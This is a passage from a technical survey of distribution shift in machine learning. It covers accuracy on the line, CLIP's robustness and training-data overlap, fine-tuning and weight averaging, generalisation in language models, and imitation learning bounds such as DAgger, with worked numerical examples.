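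Another suite, WILDS, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2021, collects shifts that occur in real applications. In its Camelyon dataset, a model must detect tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, some of which are absent from training. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the domains are defined by the demographic groups the comments mention. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies of DomainBed and WILDS in which no specialised method consistently outperformed ordinary training.

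### What ordinary accuracy predicts

If specialised methods seldom help, a developer might simply pick the model with the best ordinary accuracy, which works very well for some shifts. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models on it and many other test sets, in 213 conditions altogether. All 78 models with standard training were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original, although people do about equally well on both. But the ranking of the models hardly changed. On a log-odds scale, ordinary accuracy explained essentially all the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy between standard models ($r^2=1.00$). It explained 95% on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 83% on one set of video frames.

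Few models did better than this relationship predicts. Most of the exceptions among the more accurate models were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and they beat their predicted scores by only 1 or 2 points. Another model trained on one of the same large datasets, which has 300 million images, scored slightly below its prediction.

Networks trained to resist adversarial changes were a different kind of exception. Taori and colleagues took the worst frame from each short stretch of video. On one set of these frames, the adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the networks they were derived from.

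Researchers call this pattern *accuracy on the line*, and Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition of it from work by Miller and colleagues (2021). A set of models has the property if some constant $a$ satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q(f))\right|\le\epsilon$$

for every model $f$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With a small $\epsilon$ and a positive $a$, better ordinary accuracy goes with better accuracy under shift. The pattern holds for satellite images and wildlife photographs as well as for ImageNet, and across different architectures and lengths of training. It is much weaker for Camelyon's tissue slides.

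The shape of the relationship also depends on how the test images were selected. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than that network score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise steeply among more accurate models, so a straight line fitted to either group would predict the other badly.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

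On Camelyon, models with the same accuracy at the training hospitals can differ widely at a new one. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this kind of problem *underspecification*, meaning that the training data and the ordinary test don't determine which of several equally good models a developer gets. Suppose that cows and camels also differ in a third clue, such as their call, which is 90% reliable everywhere. A model that follows the call and a model that follows the background both score 90% on an ordinary test set, however large the test set is. When the backgrounds are reversed, the model that follows the call still scores 90%, but the other scores 10%.

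Underspecification and accuracy on the line are compatible because each depends on the shift. Accuracy on ImageNet closely predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2, so models that are equally accurate on the first should have similar accuracy on the second, but the same models could differ more on another test set.

### Shifts too mild to expose a spurious feature

Accuracy on the line seems to suggest that models don't often rely on spurious features that fail under shift. If they did, some gains in ordinary accuracy should lower accuracy on the shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues (2022) saw no such trade-off across 172 pairs of datasets. This could mean that harmful spurious features are rare, or that the benchmarks contain few shifts that would reveal them.

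The cows and camels example shows how a benchmark can miss the problem. Suppose a model classifies some fraction of photographs by background and the rest by shape. As before, the shape is 75% reliable everywhere and the background is 90% reliable in training.

| How often the model follows the background | Ordinary accuracy | Test background 80% reliable | Test background 10% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
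| Never | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the time | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Always | 90% | 80% | 10% |

On the milder shift, models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to have higher test accuracy, so relying on the background improves a model's benchmark score. Ordinary accuracy and test accuracy trade off only if the background becomes less reliable than the shape.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmark datasets they examined still display accuracy on the line. They argue that these datasets are misspecified because researchers use them to test for reliance on spurious features, which the datasets can't reveal.

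Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, gives a medical example. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube that doctors had inserted after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. A second hospital's X-rays wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, because its treated patients have tubes too. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change relationships like the one between the tube and the diagnosis.

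A benchmark with accuracy on the line can fairly be called misspecified when people use it to test for spurious features, but it still has other uses. If a developer expects shifts as mild as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, such a benchmark is the right one, and choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy is sensible. Selecting only benchmarks without this pattern would also distort our idea of how common harmful shifts are.

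### Averages that hide a reversal

A single test set can contain both kinds of shift. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues searched existing test sets for subsets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which test examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, looks for the subset of a given size whose accuracy has the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. They checked the chosen subsets on models not used in the search.

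The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Hidden domain | Examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
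| Terra Incognita, one camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset. It stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples, so OODSelect is not simply selecting hard examples. The subsets it selects also have some recognisable features. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tend to show bobcats centred and in daylight.

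These results are a reason not to infer from a good average that spurious features are absent. They don't show how much harm the spurious features do, because a correlation measures the direction and consistency of a relationship, not its size. Suppose that between the least and most accurate models in a set, accuracy falls from 66% to 65% on 77% of the images and rises from 50% to 80% on the rest. The correlation on the larger subset could be strongly negative, yet the most accurate model is only one point worse than the least accurate there and about 6 points better overall. Wrong labels might also explain some of the smaller subsets, since a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often.

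A developer can't find these subsets before deployment, because the search needs labels from the test domain. Someone with a labelled test set can still use the method to find the kinds of example on which performance gets worse as models otherwise improve. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Teney and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that some real datasets depart from the usual positive correlation without such a search, provided the models are varied enough.

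### Recent tests on tables and physics

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify images. Two studies from 2026 address similar questions about *foundation models*, which developers pretrain on a broad collection of data so that others can use them for many tasks.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of these models, including four versions of TabPFN, on three datasets from the TableShift benchmark without further training. The first task was to predict who votes in the southern United States from data on other regions. The second was to predict high levels of lead in children's blood when household poverty levels differed between the training and test data. The third was to predict who repays a loan when the proportion of people who repaid differed between the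 training and test data.

Loza and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The differences between ordinary and shifted scores were modest, ranging from 0.003 on the voting data to 0.060 on the lead data. They say that every model got worse under shift, although their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few slight improvements. Two models needed too much memory to run on the voting data.

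Models that scored better on ordinary test data also tended to score better on shifted data, as TableShift had found for older models. The loan data fit this pattern less well. Ordinary scores all lay between 0.70 and 0.74, but shifted scores varied more, and the two highest belonged to models with middling ordinary scores. The ranking by ordinary score was uncertain, however, because there were only 278 ordinary test cases, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.03.

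Using ROC-AUC also limits what the loan results can show. It compares positive cases with negative ones, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each, and a pure label shift would leave it unchanged. Any real fall in ROC-AUC on the loan data must therefore come from some other change. The measure also can't detect the false alarms that a change in proportions causes.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, used simulated data, which gave them more control over the shift. The models receive five frames of a changing physical system, such as a wave or a chemical reaction, and predict the next ten. Chu and colleagues varied the time between frames and the complexity of the starting state, with five levels of each, and trained the models on three of the 25 combinations. They tested five architectures on eight kinds of physical system,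 with one version of each architecture that had no pretraining and three pretrained versions of different sizes.

The error was 7 to 8 times as large in the hardest combinations as in the familiar ones. Changing the time between frames beyond the range seen in training did much more damage than changing the starting state. Errors varied widely even under familiar conditions, from a median of about 1% on the easiest system to 133% for one model on waves, where predicting zero everywhere would have given 100%.

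Neither pretraining nor increasing model size reliably reduced error. When Chu and colleagues compared models of the same size, pretraining increased the error in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and physical system. Larger pretrained models did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of cases.

Training on more complex examples reduced the error under familiar conditions but increased the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error. Like the drop in accuracy, this ratio can get worse while predictions improve. For example, if the familiar error falls from 10% to 5% and the unfamiliar error falls from 70% to 50%, the ratio rises from 7 to 10.

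## Larger and more varied training data

The specialised methods covered so far change how a model learns from a fixed set of training data. A developer can also change the data. When image models' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points usually fall near a line, and most of the accurate models above that line were trained on unusually large datasets.

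Broad data can help in two ways. The model may learn features that transfer to domains absent from the data, or the data may already contain the domain that a benchmark treats as new. The cows and camels example illustrates the first. Suppose a developer has photographs from a country where the background is 90% reliable and adds some from a country where it is 10% reliable. If the added photographs are a share $s$ of the total, the background's overall reliability is $0.9-0.8s$, which drops below the shape's 75% once $s$ exceeds about 19%. Ordinary training then produces a model that relies on the shape and scores 75% in every country, including those absent from the training data.

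A more flexible model might recognise which country a photograph comes from and learn a separate rule for each. It would score 90% in both training countries, but only 50% in a third country where it still relied on the background, which carried no information. It would therefore rank above the model that learned shape if a benchmark tested on the second country, but below it if the benchmark tested on the third.

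### CLIP's results on shifted images

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a caption. In training, the networks learned to pick out an image's caption from 32,768 candidates. To classify photographs, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose caption best matches each photograph. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the task.

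The table compares zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had ordinary training on ImageNet. Both score 76.2% on ImageNet's own test set.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected like the originals | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
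| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and scenes | 32.6% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.2% |

The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because its images were chosen to make a network much like the ResNet-101 fail. The other gains, of 6 to 51 points, don't have this problem and were far larger than those of any earlier method.

OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, conjectures that earlier models were like students who revise only from past exam papers, since they trained on the benchmark's own data and CLIP did not. It also reports that CLIP did poorly on images its training data hadn't covered. CLIP read 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while people read 99.75%. A larger model of the same type, described in LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, had the same weakness. It scored 92.1% on ImageNet-R but only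 71.6% on MNIST. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's advantage was largely confined to natural shifts like those in the table, and that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the other kinds of shift tested.

### Language supervision or the choice of images

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its effective robustness: the amount of data, the distribution of images, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the loss function. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

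To test the effect of captions in training, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. When accuracy under distribution shift was plotted against standard accuracy, both sets of models fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

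They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping a web collection and removing most of the language. A CLIP model trained on 15 million captioned Flickr images scored 37.9% on ImageNet and 19.9% on average under shift. A second model learned features from the same images without any text, then learned to classify from 1.7 million of them that they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% and 18.8%, with similar effective robustness.

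Rewording the classification captions in more than a hundred ways gave no real gain. Some rewordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-like loss functions also showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters much more than the captions, but they don't separate the effect of diversity from that of overlap with the test sets. Some of the measured advantage may also come from using ImageNet as the ordinary test set, the problem Shi and colleagues identified.

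### Removing similar images and whole styles

OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training images, but the LAION collection of 400 million captioned images is open, and CLIP models trained on it do about as well as OpenAI's. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION contains near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near copies of only 0.04%. A CLIP model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match and up to 69% of those with near copies.

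That correlation doesn't prove that the copies helped, because common subjects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. So the researchers retrained on a subset of LAION that resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet does. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to that test image.

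Deleting 8.3 million of the 201 million training images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on the ordinary test set would be expected to score about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained.

But many sketches also remained after pruning. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the dataset pruned for all six test sets, or more than 11 million images.

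For this second study they labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images, which preserve fine texture, from renditions, which simplify it. That gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table compares CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
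|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely affected accuracy on natural images. The relative gap between natural-only and random training data was about as large with 4 million images as with 57 million. The natural-only data probably still contained some renditions. The classifier's precision was 98%, so around a million of the "natural" images may not have been natural, and a model trained on no renditions might score below 17.8%.

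The natural-only models were as robust as models trained on the full mixture on shifted sets of natural photographs, such as ObjectNet. Broad photographic data therefore helps with unfamiliar photographs. It is unclear whether this is transfer or coverage, because the training data wasn't filtered to remove the unusual poses and scenes that ObjectNet tests.

The two studies' results are compatible, although the second is presented as a direct challenge to the first. Deleting the closest matches from the training data lowers accuracy by about 5 points, and deleting the whole style lowers it by more than half. One explanation is that CLIP learns what sketches look like from sketches of other things, learns what dogs look like from photographs, and combines the two. Consistent with this, models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.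 A direct test would be to remove every sketch of certain animals from the training data and then test on sketches of those animals.

CLIP classifies sketches well whatever the reason, which is enough for someone who only wants to classify sketches. The reason matters to someone who takes CLIP's score on sketches as evidence of how well it would classify images in a style missing from its training data.

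### Data augmentation

A developer who can't collect varied data can sometimes create it. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated, blurred or recoloured images, with their labels unchanged. Pasting cows and camels onto random backgrounds would stop the background from predicting the label, and ordinary training would then produce a model that relies on the animal's shape. But the developer has to know in advance that the background is the problem.

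Augmentation works best against the shifts it imitates. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks on distorted images. The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but generalised very poorly to others, even when the distortions looked alike to people. Taori and colleagues similarly found that robustness to artificial changes is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones.

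### How fine-tuning loses robustness

Developers often continue training a broadly trained model on their own, narrower data. OpenAI found that fitting a new last layer to CLIP with ImageNet's labels raised its ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points but did not improve its average accuracy across seven shifted test sets. Fine-tuning the whole network can reduce accuracy on shifted data.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with linear models. In a version small enough to solve by hand, the right answer is $x_1+x_2$. The pretrained network computes a feature $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which already equals the right answer. A new last layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0.

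Training only the last layer leads to $v=1$, and the model is right everywhere. Training everything changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until $vb_1=1$, but never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is absent from the data. With small steps, $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of $-1$, so training ends at $b_1=1.27$ and $v=0.79$. The model now predicts

$$x_1+0.79\,x_2$$

The model makes no errors on the fine-tuning data, but it underestimates the effect of $x_2$ by 21%. If $v$ had started at 2, it would have overestimated the effect by 82%. Fine-tuning changed the features for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, and the last layer suits only the changed features.

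This suggests fixing the problem by training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ would already be 1 when full training began, so there would be no error to correct and nothing would change. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on six tasks with ten shifted test sets.

| Procedure | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Train the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
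| Train the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two were designed to reproduce the original data closely. About a third of the total gap between the methods came from one dataset, DomainNet, where full fine-tuning was worse even on ordinary test images. When the pretrained features were poorer, full fine-tuning did better on both ordinary and shifted images, since poor features need correcting.

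Measurements inside the networks only partly support the explanation. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images just 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones, whereas in the linear model unfamiliar directions don't move at all. The two-stage procedure moved both by about a twentieth as much, as the theory predicts.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, propose averaging instead. If $\theta_0$ is the list of a zero-shot model's parameters and $\theta_1$ the list after fine-tuning, they use

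$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The table shows results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, with shifted accuracy averaged over the five test sets in the first table of this section.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| New last layer | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

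The averaged model beats both of the models it combines on both measures, and it takes no more compute to run than either. The best value of $\alpha$ for the shifted sets would have given 77.4%, so a developer without test data loses little by choosing one half. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, averaging scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than fine-tuning, and at most 0.3 points lower on ordinary data.

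It is surprising that averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models works, because averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than guessing. Fine-tuning seems to stay in a region around the pretrained model where accuracy remains high everywhere along the line between the two models. When only the last layer differs, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ordinary images, so the more accurate model tends to determine the combined prediction. *Model soups* (2022) extends the idea to averaging several fine-tuned models instead of keeping the one that does best on validation data.

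Averaging also makes the choice of settings less risky. Two learning rates gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted data, a difference that ordinary validation data could not have revealed. But averaging and two-stage training can only preserve robustness that the pretrained model already had, including any that came from having seen sketches.

### Language models on unseen rules, lengths and formats

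The same question is harder to answer for language models because their training text covers so much. Researchers therefore build tasks in which they control how the training and test data differ.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. One task was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 at test. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" at test. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules.

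| Task | Before further training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on every task, with the largest drop in navigation. Reinforcement learning improved it on every task, though only slightly in the card game. Reinforcement learning needed a short period of supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model would give answers in a usable form.

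A reply, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), traces much of the failure to the training prompts. If every prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore it and still get every training answer right. With varied prompts, supervised fine-tuning handled new rules in the card game and in a box-pushing puzzle. Adding worked reasoning to the solutions helped with harder versions of both, and varied prompts and worked reasoning together matched or beat reinforcement learning. The first study's title therefore overstates its result, because at least part of the problem was a lack of variety in the supervised data, which a developer can fix without changing the training method.

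Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. The models learned to transform strings of letters step by step, for example by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They were almost perfect on combinations of transformations that had appeared in training, but almost always failed on new combinations of the same transformations. They also failed on strings longer or shorter than those in training, and small changes to the prompt's format lowered accuracy. A little fine-tuning on a new combination quickly fixed the failure. Zhao, Tan and colleagues interpret this as widening the training distribution rather than teaching the model to reason.

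These models were tiny and had seen only a handful of transformations, so they had little chance to learn that steps can be recombined. The experiment shows that writing out intermediate steps doesn't guarantee transfer, but it can't show what broad pretraining adds. *OMEGA* (2025) fine-tuned larger pretrained models on families of mathematical problems. The models improved clearly on harder problems from the same families, much less on problems that combined skills from separate families, and hardly at all on problems that needed an unfamiliar strategy. This pattern is similar to the small models' results, though the severity differs. All these experiments used narrow fine-tuning tasks and models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so they are better evidence about how the variety of training data affects transfer than about what current models can do.

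### When nobody knows what the training data contain

A company that fine-tunes a model trained on most of the public web may know nothing about its future users' data, even though the model has already seen a great deal of similar material. For such a model, an "unknown test distribution" can no longer simply mean one that is not in the training set. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining novelty separately for each stage of training. A coding request in an odd format, for example, may resemble the pretraining text but nothing in the later examples of how to follow instructions. If the model fails, it probably lacks practice with the format rather than knowledge of programming, and these two problems have different remedies.

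They also distinguish training distributions by whether outsiders have a representative sample, only partial information or nothing at all. When the training data are secret, their definition can't determine whether an input is new. Even when the data are open, people can disagree about what counts as new. In their first study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose not to test CLIP on an entirely unseen style because they saw no clear way to say where "sketch" ends. They gave tattoos and small drawings on photographed objects as hard cases. For their second study they had to choose a boundary, and they based it on texture.

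Some inputs are certain to be new. Wang and colleagues point out that adjusting a model's parameters cannot supply a fact missing from both its training data and the data available at deployment, such as an event after training ended or the contents of a private document. They also say that it cannot enable exact calculations beyond what any feasible network can do, but this claim is less certain because it relies on the failures of existing networks.

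An evaluator who can't inspect the training data can still write test questions after the model's training has ended, or generate tasks from random rules. Either way, the model won't have seen the exact answers, but it may have seen thousands of similar questions. A good score therefore shows that the model can handle new examples of that kind, but not how it would do on a kind of problem its training data never included.

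## Policies in new environments

A policy can face two kinds of distribution shift. It causes the first itself, because its actions affect what it observes next, and a mistake can lead to situations that its training data don't include. A classifier that mislabels one photograph, by contrast, still receives the same next photograph. The second kind occurs when people use the policy in a new environment, such as an unseen game level or a robot with a repositioned camera.

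### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded actions from the recorded observations. For example, a good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few views from the verge. A policy that drifts onto the verge has seen few examples of what to do there and will probably make more mistakes.

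Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $\epsilon$ the policy's average error rate on the situations the expert meets, and $J$ the expected total cost, with each step costing at most 1. For a policy $\pi$ and an expert $\pi^*$,

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

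With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which means failing at every step. The actual number of mistakes depends on what happens after the first one:

| After a mistake | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The next step is unaffected | 1 |
| The policy stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| The policy never recovers | 37 |
| The policy never recovers, and makes all its first mistakes at step 1 | 100 |

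In the last row, an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps means that the policy always gets the first step wrong. The second row uses a formula from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) for a policy that takes its own previous output as an input. Mistakes accumulate much less in short tasks. A policy that never recovers makes about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps, and about 70 times as many in a task ten times as long.

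### DAgger

The bound improves if $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the situations that the policy itself meets. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now suppose the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds cost only if it disagrees with the expert there, and it then adds at most $u$. Adding up all $T$ steps gives

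$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

In the example, this is 1 if $u=1$ and 5 if $u=5$. If the expert can't recover from a mistake either, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the bound is no better than before.

The developer therefore wants to train on the situations the policy will meet, but these depend on the policy that the training produces. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's method, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), deals with this by alternating between acting and training:

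1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record the situations it meets.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, so that a poor early policy doesn't spend all its time in hopeless situations. If the loss function is suitable and data are unlimited, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, one of the resulting policies has an average loss, in the situations it encounters, close to the lowest that any available policy achieves on all the collected data. That lowest loss may be above 1%, because a policy that can copy driving in the middle of the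 road may be too simple to copy recovery from the verge as well.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps from a human driver, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each one lap long, the kart never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings included no examples of getting free of one. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck during training and so learned how to get free.

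### Imitation without further questions to the expert

DAgger needs an expert to label situations throughout training, which is often expensive. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that behaviour cloning can often avoid quadratic growth in error without this labelling. They assume that the candidate policies include the expert's, and that the policy applies the same rule at every step.

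Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and training finds a policy that matches every recorded action. With $n$ recordings and $N$ candidate policies, the chance that this policy departs from the expert at *any* point in a new run is roughly $\ln N/n$. For a million candidates and 1,400 recordings, this is about 1% per run. In a task of 100 steps, a departure can create a shortfall of at most 100 relative to the expert, so the expected shortfall is at most about 1. The first example's error rate of 1% per step is much worse. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, questioning the expert during training can't improve on this result. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the policy's shortfall.

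A robot arm's movements are continuous, so a learned policy can come close to the expert's action but rarely matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step magnified a deviation by 10%, one millimetre would become almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This can happen even in a system that settles down when left alone. In their construction, the policy controls one of two systems that can't be told apart from the recordings, and imitating the expert closely in both would destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

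The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most a fixed amount of added noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunking and diffusion policies, two common techniques, reduce the problem. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions before observing the state again. Diffusion policies generate actions by a more complex random process. Sufficiently varied recordings also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can provide this variety, because the expert then has to correct the resulting errors. The policy still needs examples of recovery, but developers can sometimes collect them without repeatedly questioning the expert.

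### Training levels and test levels

Researchers who study policies in new environments usually assume a distribution over environments. They train a policy on $n$ environments sampled from it, then measure the policy's average reward in newly sampled ones. In *zero-shot* evaluation, the policy gets no further training in the new environments. Each environment is a domain, so this is domain generalisation with training and test domains from the same distribution.

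Video games suit this kind of research because a program can generate any number of levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. They trained each policy by reinforcement learning for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved in training / in testing.

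| Training levels | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 99.4% / 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% / 70.5% | 99.2% / 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 97.7% / 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 98.0% / 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 98.1% / 98.3% |

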